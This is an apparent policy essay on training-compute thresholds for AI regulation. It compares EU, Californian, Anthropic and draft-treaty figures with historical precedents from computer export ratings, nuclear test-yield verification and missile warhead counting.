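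The framework became the basis of a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the bill represents the framework's proposals. The bill would override some state AI laws, so Congress could replace a threshold of 10^26 with Europe's figure. It would also let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI safety advocates objected that this restriction would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise the bill. The advocates' objection was not about the compute threshold.

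Sacks objected to the threshold. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the end of November he added that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so the rules could protect Anthropic and its biggest rivals from competition.

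Four imaginary companies show where this objection applies. Each has trained only one large model.

| Company and model | EU today | EU, if raised to 10^26 | California | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, frontier model, 8 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered unless designated | Not covered | Covered |
| Large company, frontier model, 3 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
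| Start-up with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending, 3 × 10^25 | Covered unless rebutted | Not covered unless designated | Not covered | Not covered |
| Established firm with $600 million in AI revenue, outdated model, 1.2 × 10^25 | Covered unless rebutted | Not covered unless designated | Not covered | Covered |

The start-up would have no duties under Anthropic's framework, because it meets neither financial test. If the bill keeps those tests, Sacks's objection is weak for small firms. It is stronger against the European rule, which has no revenue test. It also has some force for the established firm in the last row, which would have the same duties as the leading developers even though its model is well behind the frontier. Companies like that will become more common as AI revenue grows and a 10^25 FLOP training run gets cheaper, which may be what Sacks meant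 by "eventually".

His argument that 10^25 is a hundred times below the frontier is less persuasive. If developers can build frontier models with less than 10^26, the gap for those models is less than tenfold. The first company in the table is a difficult case for a 10^26 threshold, because its model is among the most capable in the world but California's definition doesn't cover it.

Anthropic could also have handled the established firm through a rebuttal procedure like the EU's, which would remove much of the burden that worries Sacks but give officials more work.

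### Why better algorithms and limited staff pull in opposite directions

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today, and better algorithms cut that requirement by a factor of three each year. Suppose also that the largest training run grows fourfold a year, starting from 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. Neither rate is extreme, since Nesov guesses that the new methods of 2026 are worth about a factor of three, and Heim and Koessler reported fourfold annual growth.

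| Years from now | Compute needed for the same ability | Largest training run | One tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 7.4 × 10^27 | 7.4 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^28 | 2.9 × 10^27 |

A government that wants to cover every model with the dangerous ability has to lower its threshold to 3.7 × 10^24 within three years. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

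The number of models above any fixed threshold grows every year, and it would grow much faster if the threshold fell. Regulators have to read each notification, judge each rebuttal and check each safety report. An office with the staff to examine ten models a year thoroughly could handle the three known models above 10^26, but not the 33 to 55 that may have been above 10^25 in mid-2025. If it tried, it would probably give the most dangerous models less attention than they needed. Low thresholds are also harder to enforce between rival states, because a developer can reach them with a smaller and less conspicuous cluster.

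Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends partly on the kind of risk. It should fall if the worry is a specific ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because a model with that ability is dangerous no matter how many better models exist. It can rise with the frontier if the worry is new abilities, because these will tend to appear first in the most advanced models.

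On this reasoning, the EU's and California's thresholds would each suit the other's law better. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours a rising threshold, while California defines catastrophic risk by a fixed number of casualties or amount of damage, which favours a falling one. Yet the EU's threshold is the lower of the two.

Better algorithms also affect comparisons between countries. American export controls give Chinese developers a strong reason to train models with less compute. If a Chinese company matched an American model with a third of the compute, a shared threshold could cover the American model but not the equally capable Chinese one. China's existing rules on public AI services avoid this problem because they don't depend on training compute.

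### Ways to revise a threshold

In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which amends specified parts of a law without a full new vote. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons for a change, which could raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while cheaper computation is a reason to raise it because more developers can reach it. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators by delegated act. It has not yet changed the figure of 10^25.

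California relies on its technology department's annual review, and the first is due four weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. A lower threshold would meet the review's criteria equally well, because it would be just as simple and as easy to apply before training. But the legislature could ignore the department's advice. South Korea's government can act faster because its threshold is in a presidential decree.

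At the rates in the table, a threshold that was right when a legislature adopted it would be too high by a factor of three after a year. That error is tolerable given how roughly developers measure compute, but after five years the factor would be about 240. Regular review is therefore useful only if somebody has both the power and the duty to act on its findings.

A third method is to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, so that it adjusts automatically. At one tenth of the Grok-3 estimate, the threshold would now be 4.6 × 10^25, just high enough to exclude Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25. If officials instead accepted Sacks's figure of 10^27 for the leading models, the threshold would be 10^26. The rule would therefore depend on a number that companies mostly keep secret, and one company that announced an enormous run, or exaggerated its size, could free many of its competitors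 from regulation. Using the average of the five largest verified runs would make it harder for one company to shift the threshold. Developers would also need to know the threshold before they began training, so a regulator might publish it once a year and apply it to runs that started in the following twelve months.

The main drawback of a moving threshold, even with perfect data, is that it keeps the regulator's workload steady by exempting models that would have caused widespread alarm two years earlier. After two years at the assumed rates, the threshold would be 7.4 × 10^26 FLOP and algorithms would be nine times as efficient. A model just below the threshold would be exempt, though it would be as capable as one that takes about 6.6 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, which is some 14 times the estimate for Grok-3.

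A government could make the choice of any single threshold matter less by attaching different duties to different thresholds. Above a low threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, a large developer would only have to report its training compute and a few standard test results. The expensive duties would depend on those results or, for models that nobody has tested yet, on a much higher compute threshold. Officials could then lower the reporting threshold as algorithms improved without imposing audits and safety frameworks on every company that crossed it. The EU's notification and rebuttal procedure already provides most of what this would require, but at present the full set of duties applies while developers wait for a decision on their rebuttal.

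## How states agreed on technical measures before AI

Governments argued over how to measure dangerous technology, and how often to move a threshold, long before they regulated AI models. Exporting countries agreed on a formula for rating computers. The United States and the Soviet Union limited the size of their nuclear tests, although each could measure the other's tests only from a distance. They also limited missile warheads by counting every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of them, so that neither side had to look inside every missile.

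### Rating computers for export

From 1991 to 2006, the United States rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The exporter took the speed of each processing unit and multiplied it by an adjustment for the length of the numbers it worked on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) reprinted the adjustment in the rule that replaced CTP for computers:

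adjustment = 1/3 + (number of bits ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 16-bit operation as half. The exporter then added the units together, applying a discount that grew with the number of units and was larger if the connections between them were slow.

Countries that used this unit could still disagree about the limit. The United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, had coordinated their sales since 1984. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that the United States raised the limit under their agreement to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993; Japan protested that Washington had acted alone, and it raised its own limit only to 1,500.

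Since 1996, the main forum for such decisions has been the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The group includes Russia but not China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements* (2016), the participants change the control lists by consensus at annual meetings. A single state can therefore block a change. But each government makes its own licensing decisions. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that no member can overturn another's decision, and that a member may sell what another has refused to sell.

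By the early 2000s CTP had become hard to use. Exporters sometimes needed secret details of a machine's design to calculate it, and experts still disagreed about the result. Cheap processors also had new circuits for fast arithmetic on short numbers, which helped with video and sound but not with the scientific work that worried officials, such as simulating nuclear weapons. CTP counted those operations, which overstated a machine's scientific ability by up to a factor of two.

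The United States and Japan proposed a replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), and the other Wassenaar members accepted it unanimously in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) lists what an export rating needs: it must be easy to calculate, independent of software, open to government audit, and a single number for each computer. The formula is:

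APP = sum over all processors of (W × R)

R is the processor's peak speed on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions of additions and multiplications per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors, which were typical of specialised supercomputers, apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), and the first control level was 0.75 WT.

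One of the guide's examples is a Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 ordinary AMD processors. Each performs 0.0052 trillion operations per second, so the machine's APP is 0.3 × 0.0052 × 1,024, or about 1.6 WT, more than twice the control level. Another example is a cluster of ordinary servers with the same processors, four to a server, connected by standard Ethernet. Its APP is 0.00624 WT no matter how many servers it has, because such a cluster counts as a single server under the rules.

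Congress's audit office, the GAO, had already found that people could link uncontrolled computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, far above the 28,000 limit for sales to countries such as China and Russia. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system ineffective for this reason. The new formula didn't solve the problem. It focused on specialised supercomputers, whose sale governments could still hope to control. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that China already had clusters on the list of the world's fastest machines.

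### What a 64-bit measure misses

APP excludes arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits, so a processor that can't do 64-bit arithmetic has a rating of zero. Suppose an AI chip performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits but only 1 trillion at 64 bits. Its APP is 0.3 WT, the same as if it had no 16-bit circuits. Under CTP's adjustment, its 16-bit work would have counted as 500 trillion operations per second.

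The table compares how much one operation counts under four measures, taking a 64-bit operation as 1.

| Bits | CTP | APP | TPP | Training-compute thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |

Leaving out short numbers was a sensible correction in 2005, because they inflated the ratings of ordinary computers. But AI developers later began doing most of their work with short numbers. APP still registers chips that also serve scientific computing, such as the H100, but a maker that gives up 64-bit speed to fit more AI circuits improves its chip for AI while lowering the chip's APP. Negotiators who choose a measure of AI hardware today could make a similar mistake if developers change how they train models.

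### How often the levels rose

| Year of the American rule | Level above which exports needed a licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, 2,000 for military buyers |
| 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for the same countries |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | 0.75 WT |
| 2023 | 70 WT, up from 29 |

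The limit rose nearly a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002, almost doubling each year on average. By 2004 a new desktop computer could perform 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the level that had defined a high-performance computer in 1992. After the change of formula, the limit rose another 93-fold in 17 years.

Officials mostly based these levels on what the market already offered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that new commercial servers were about to exceed 29 WT, and that 70 WT would leave room for "a few years' growth". The bureau expected no change in the number of licence applications. A level chosen this way keeps that number steady but gives little indication of what a buyer could do with the machine. In 2000 the GAO complained that the president's reports justifying two increases did not explain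 how military uses of computers at the new levels would affect national security. After the rise to 190,000 MTOPS, the GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again called for more thorough analysis.

The system was slow even though its members reached agreement every year. The Wassenaar members agreed on 70 WT in December 2021, and the United States changed its limit 15 months later, in March 2023. If AI training runs grow fourfold a year, they grow more than fivefold in that time.

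Agreement on APP was possible because only a few countries made the most powerful machines, exporters could usually calculate the rating from published data, and each government kept control of its own licences. The members also shared an interest in keeping their companies on equal terms. Rivals could agree without trusting each other. Russia helped adopt the lists while American rules still treated it as a country of concern, and in the 1990s it reportedly evaded those rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory. After two years of negotiations, Russia moved the computers to a commercial computing centre.

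The record of these controls suggests that a rating from a data sheet is easier to agree on than a measure of useful work. The guide to APP notes that better software could double a program's performance on the same computer, but APP's designers excluded such gains because they wanted a number that didn't depend on software. China was a target of the controls and had no part in choosing the measure, so the record doesn't show that the United States and China could agree on one.

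### A limit of 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear weapons tests to an explosive force, or yield, of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It is the closest case of rivals agreeing on a number before agreeing on how to measure it. Timerbaev, who served on the Soviet delegation, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the two sides wrote the text in about three weeks and printed it with a blank space for the limit. Their leaders filled in the number at a summit in Moscow.

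The Soviet ministries first wanted a quota for each size of test, with one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on for smaller sizes. The delegation dropped the idea partly because it would have needed strict monitoring that Moscow wasn't willing to accept, whereas a single limit was much simpler to check.

Accounts of how the leaders reached 150 kilotons differ. An American official told Timerbaev that the US military had wanted 600, that the two foreign ministers had settled on 200, and that President Nixon then insisted on 150. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) say the American position rose from a recommended 75 kilotons to an offer of 100, and then to 150 at the defense secretary's insistence. Because seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these three levels, they think Washington chose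 150 because it would barely affect the American weapons programme.

The limit was also easier to accept because it did not take effect until 1976. Both countries used the interval to test larger warheads for their next generation of missiles. Governments can more readily agree to a limit that won't stop anything they urgently want to do, though such a limit also achieves less.

### The dispute over Soviet yields

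An underground explosion sends waves through the earth that distant instruments can record. American analysts measured the size of these waves and converted it into a yield with a formula of this kind:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

They had worked out A and B mainly from explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on cold, solid rock that transmits the waves strongly, so an explosion there looked larger from far away than the same explosion in Nevada. The United States had known about the problem since 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

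As a remedy, the treaty required each country to give the other the yields of two past explosions in each geologically distinct testing area, so that analysts could calibrate their formulas. But the exchange was due only when the treaty was ratified, and the US Senate withheld its consent partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately enough. The data that could have eased those doubts did not arrive until 1988. Even then, a country could have supplied false yields, and the treaty gave the other side no independent way to check them.

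Meanwhile, each government questioned the other's tests. A document that Timerbaev kept records 13 American inquiries between 1976 and early 1985 and eight Soviet ones. In 1977, the US Air Force's scientific advisers accepted that estimates of Soviet tests needed correcting, but they recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating the tests. During the 1980s, the US government repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

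Critics of the Soviet Union thought even this correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had adjusted its yield estimates instead of confronting Moscow, making tests that had looked like 300 kilotons appear legal. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) blamed the accusations of Soviet violations on a failure to allow properly for geology.

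The best evidence favours the geological explanation. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. The study concluded that the pattern was consistent with Soviet compliance. Van der Vink directed the study, so his later paper with Paine does not independently confirm it, though the study also cites statistical work by an American weapons laboratory.

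### What a margin of error means

Officials usually described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. For a test of exactly 150 kilotons, this meant that 95% of measurements would fall between 75 and 300. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine object that a country planning a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of a reading at or below 150, and the same chance of a reading above 600. If the errors were independent, the chance of two such tests both measuring at or below 150 would be less than one in 1,600.

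Combining different kinds of seismic wave also reduces random error. If each of Z independent methods is accurate to within a factor of K, the combined estimate is accurate to within:

combined factor = K^(1 ÷ √Z)

With K equal to 2, combining two methods reduces the factor to 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Random errors partly cancel, but a mistake about the geology would skew the estimate for every test at the site in the same direction. Only calibration could remove that error, and the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that it would reduce the factor to about 1.3.

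This is close to the 30% error that the European Commission allows for training compute, but the two margins create different opportunities to cheat. A country testing a bomb couldn't control the random error in the other side's instruments, but an AI developer makes the estimate itself and can choose the method that gives the lower figure.

### From the joint experiment to ratification

President Reagan wanted a different technique, called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the yield. The administration said the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. It required foreign staff at the test site and could not detect a secret test elsewhere.

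In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other measure an explosion at its own test site. CORRTEX put the Nevada explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty's limit of 150, while distant Soviet seismic instruments gave 140. American officials declared the test compliant. According to Timerbaev, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet side, later said the yield was really 180. All these figures are within a factor of 1.3 of the limit, so the experiment showed both governments that a test conducted in good faith near the limit could appear to exceed it. The treaty had allowed for this by excusing one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

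New measurement rules followed in June 1990. They gave inspectors access to test sites and rock samples, and let them measure large explosions with both shock-wave and seismic methods. The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits to the success of the joint experiment. But the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so inspectors never used the new rules to measure a Soviet test. The rules are good evidence that rivals can agree on intrusive measurement, but not that such measurement would have settled later disputes.

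Politics, as well as gaps in the science, had held up agreement. van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations used doubts about measurement to put off a complete ban on testing, which both administrations opposed. They quote a former Pentagon official who wrote that some colleagues saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues because they helped delay a ban. Paine worked for an environmental group and the paper favours further limits on testing, but the official's account supports their argument. Governments that don't want a compute limit could likewise keep finding faults in any method of measuring it.

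The two governments also had to separate weapons tests from "peaceful" explosions, which the Soviet Union used for jobs such as creating underground gas stores. Since the devices were essentially the same, the governments distinguished the explosions by location. Any explosion at a test site counted as a weapons test, and peaceful explosions had to happen elsewhere. AI companies face a similar difficulty in separating safety research from work that makes models more capable, but they can run both on the same machines, so a rule based on location may not work.

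The comparison with training compute fails most clearly on detection. Stations around the world can easily detect a 150-kiloton explosion, even if the country does not announce it. A training run leaves no comparable signal. It uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does a data centre that serves customers. Two governments could repeat the joint experiment by measuring one declared training run with both sides' methods. This would help them compare estimates, but not find undeclared runs.

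### Counting missiles instead of warheads

A long-range missile can carry several nuclear warheads, but satellite photographs of its silo don't show how many are inside. So American and Soviet negotiators agreed on a fixed warhead count for each type of missile. Under the START I treaty, signed in 1991, each Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads, each American Minuteman III as three and each Trident II as eight. A force of 154 SS-18s therefore used up 1,540 of the 6,000 warheads the treaty allowed, even if some of the missiles carried fewer than ten.

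These numbers were partly technical and partly political. Flight tests gave both sides evidence of how many warheads each type of missile could carry, but the treaty deliberately counted fewer warheads for bombers than they could carry. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles could carry up to 20 of them, but each of the first 150 such bombers counted as ten warheads. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one. Negotiators accepted these lower counts partly because bombers take hours to arrive and are less suited to a surprise attack.

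When one side couldn't tell two kinds of missile launcher apart, the countries sometimes counted both as the more heavily armed kind. In the earlier SALT II talks, the Soviet Union agreed that all the launchers in two missile fields would count as holding multiple-warhead missiles, although some held single-warhead missiles. The rule overstated the Soviet force, but it avoided an argument that the two sides couldn't settle with satellite photographs.

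Governments could count chips the same way, multiplying the number of each type by an agreed capacity. Inspectors would count hardware and wouldn't need to see models or customers' data. The rule for ambiguous launchers would also be useful, since Nvidia makes the H20 from the same die as the H100. If inspectors couldn't be sure that the disabled parts would stay disabled, the two sides could count both chips as H100s. START I dealt with a similar problem when a country wanted to lower the number of warheads counted on a missile type. For a large reduction, the country generally had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and fit a new one, so that it couldn't easily restore the old number.

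The two sides would probably argue over how to rate chips. A country with many H100s would want to use arithmetic speed, and one with many H20s would prefer memory bandwidth. Missile negotiators also bargained over counting rules, but both sides were at least counting the same kind of object when they counted warheads.

AI chips would also be harder to count than missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union each had at most a few thousand long-range missiles, in silos, submarines and other launchers that satellites could watch, and new types appeared rarely. Companies own millions of AI chips, which fit in ordinary buildings, and new types come out every year. START I also supplemented satellites with inspections, in which one side could check that a selected missile carried no more warheads than its agreed number. The New START treaty of 2010 instead counted the warheads actually on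 each deployed missile, and it also used inspections.

Even a perfect count of chips would measure only a country's computing capacity. A missile that could carry ten warheads in 1991 could still carry ten in 2001, but developers keep finding ways to train better models on the same hardware. If those methods tripled training efficiency each year, a country that kept 100,000 H100s could, after two years, train models that would have required 900,000 at the start.

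## What rival states could agree on

The most detailed draft agreements on AI compute come from researchers and campaign groups, not from governments. Most of them aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so they go well beyond the reporting duties in today's laws. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which give specific figures. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote one of the four, a full treaty text titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a ceiling. The other two are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues,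 and *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has its definitions in the *Appendixes*.

| Draft | Ban on training above | Licence, registration or monitoring above | Limits on clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
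| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Extra checks above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban on running AI above 10^20 |

About 100 H100s provide 10^17 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and about 1,000 provide 10^18. Supervision of clusters would start at 16 chips under one draft and at about 1,000 under another.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the lowest thresholds. Nobody knows how much compute would produce superintelligence, and algorithms will improve before any treaty takes effect, so MIRI wants a wide margin. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, and DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much compute. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Under a ban at that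 level, people could keep using those models but could not train another from scratch. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would still allow a training run as large as Grok-3's, which used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26.

Earlier proposals differed just as much. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The lowest came from Miotti and a co-author in 2023, and *A Narrow Path* now proposes starting regulation at a level 10,000 times higher.

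### How the drafts define training and chips

The MIRI draft defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters by learning or search. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. The definition doesn't mention computation used to generate synthetic data. Inspectors would count the actual operations or their FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher. If the conversion is based on bit length, a 32-bit operation counts as two and an 8-bit operation counts as one, so a developer can't lower its total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations.

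The limits apply to each run, and the draft doesn't clearly require anyone to add successive runs together. Twelve further runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would put more than 10^24 operations into an existing model without any of them exceeding the limit of 10^23. American and Chinese inspectors could refuse these runs, because every run above 10^22 needs their written approval, but they would be relying on their discretion rather than on the definition.

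Keep the Future Human has a much broader definition. It starts from a "compute causal graph", which contains every computation whose result, if different, could have changed the model's output. The count goes back through any models that supplied training data, including all of a teacher model's training, and stops where a person made a significant change to the material. If a student model has a total of 7 × 10^24 FLOP under the European Commission's rules and its teacher took 2 × 10^26 to train, this definition would give the student 2.07 × 10^26, about 30 times as much.

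The broad definition stops a developer from hiding a large model behind a small one, but it is hard to apply. Many web pages now contain text written by chatbots, and a strict reading would add those chatbots' training compute to the total for every model trained on the pages. The definition leaves out discarded trial runs only if a person decided to discard them, so trials that an AI agent rejected might count. The appendix describes this total as the "ground truth" for regulators to approximate, but two rival states would also have to agree on the approximations.

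For hardware, the MIRI draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents, each worth 989 trillion operations per second in FP16 or a TPP of 15,824. These two figures can give different counts for other chips. A chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits and performed 8,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits would count as one H100 by the first figure and two by the second.

A cluster also needs monitoring if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. This limit matters most for chips like the H20. A cluster would need 107 standard H20s to exceed the speed limit but only 14 to exceed the memory limit. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, work on a task together or have links faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than ordinary internet connections.

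ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* uses the same lower figures as *A Narrow Path*. It would require one licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and another to run a data centre with more than 10^17 FLOP/s. It doesn't specify a number format, so the data centre threshold could mean about 100 H100s or about 50.

### The size of site that satellites can find

A limit between rivals works only if each can find out when the other breaks it. Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which an enforcement method stops working the "enforcement breaking point". For satellite surveillance, they put it at sites of about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. In the study they rely on, an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

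Cooling equipment explains the difference. A 10-megawatt site can fit in a 2,000-square-metre building but needs large chillers or cooling towers, which look out of place on a building that small. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw a large, steady load, and an inspector needs the local utility's cooperation to see the records.

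The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the operators of the data centres in that study weren't trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately concealed site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

The table shows how long sites of three sizes would take to reach each limit, in FP8 at 40% utilisation.

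| Site | Approximate power | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | 1.5 days | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years | 40 years |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | 146 days | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years |

A site just too small for satellites to find reliably could break a 10^24 limit in a day and a half and a 10^26 limit in less than five months. Satellites alone can therefore enforce only a limit close to 10^27, and only if a government doesn't combine several hidden sites or fill one with newer chips that do more work per watt.

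Better algorithms widen the gap. If their efficiency triples each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would, in three years, take a site with 1,000 H100s only 54 days to train.

Governments that want a lower threshold have to track chips instead of looking for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would remain workable as thresholds fall, because very few companies can make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan dominates advanced packaging, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors recorded every new chip at the factory, they would need to search only for chips sold before the agreement began. China's growing chip industry complicates this, because China would have to admit inspectors to its factories to give the United States the same assurance.

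### Five forms of agreement

Rival states could agree to something far short of a ban. The table compares five forms of agreement from the point of view of a government that doesn't trust the other side.

| Form | Could a distrustful party check it? | Whose hardware would it favour? | What would it reveal? | How would the parties revise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common counting method, separate thresholds | Partly, by comparing totals with declared hardware | Almost nobody's, if every operation counts once | Total for each model | Technical committee |
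| One common threshold | Only with a way to find undeclared runs | The side that needs less compute for the same ability | Which models are above it, and more under inspection | New agreement on the number |
| Mutual acceptance of reports | Hardly, without access to the other side's records | Neither side's | Little beyond the report | Each state changes its own rules |
| Declared chip capacity | Yes for large sites, poorly for small ones | Depends on whether speed or memory counts | Location and size of data centres | New ratings as chips appear |
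| Compute combined with capability tests | Only with access to the model | Neither side's directly | What the model can do, including dangerous abilities | New tests as well as new numbers |

If all three counted the same operations in the same way, the EU could keep its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, California could keep 10^26, and China could keep rules that ignore compute. The method would have to count an operation the same way whatever its number format. If it weighted operations by bit length, as TPP does, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in FP8 would count as 10^25 in 16-bit terms, and developers with the best 8-bit and 4-bit chips would report the lowest totals.

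A common threshold is simpler to announce but creates a stronger motive to cheat, particularly if crossing it is banned. It would also affect the United States first, because American companies train the largest known models. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that progress would continue below a ceiling. The parties would therefore still compete, but over methods, which are easier to hide than data centres.

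If governments accepted each other's audits of training compute, companies would avoid duplicate work. A Chinese developer that sold a model in Europe could give the Commission a total that a Chinese auditor had already checked. The EU and the United States have long accepted each other's test reports for some telecoms equipment, so the idea works between allies. It suits rivals badly, because the receiving government would have only the other's word that the total was right. The arrangement would be more credible if the two governments jointly recalculated a few randomly chosen totals. At present there would also be little to exchange, because neither Washington nor Beijing requires reports of training compute.

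Declared chip capacity is the easiest metric to inspect. Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to register its clusters, with the location, type and number of chips, and would update the register every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors could then visit a site and count the chips without seeing any model, although the draft would also show them the code and data for every run above 10^22. But the count wouldn't show which sites trained models.

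A trigger that combines compute with test scores comes closest to what governments worry about, but its effect depends on whether the rule joins the two conditions with "or" or "and". If one model takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP and does very well on a test of hacking ability, while another takes 3 × 10^25 and does badly, a rule that covers models above 10^25 FLOP *or* above a set score catches both, while one that requires 10^25 FLOP *and* the score catches neither. Test results are also easier to dispute than compute counts. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, has said that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. For an agreement between rivals, Keep the Future Human argues for hard limits that are "as unambiguous as possible", and a test score with a wide margin of error doesn't meet that standard.

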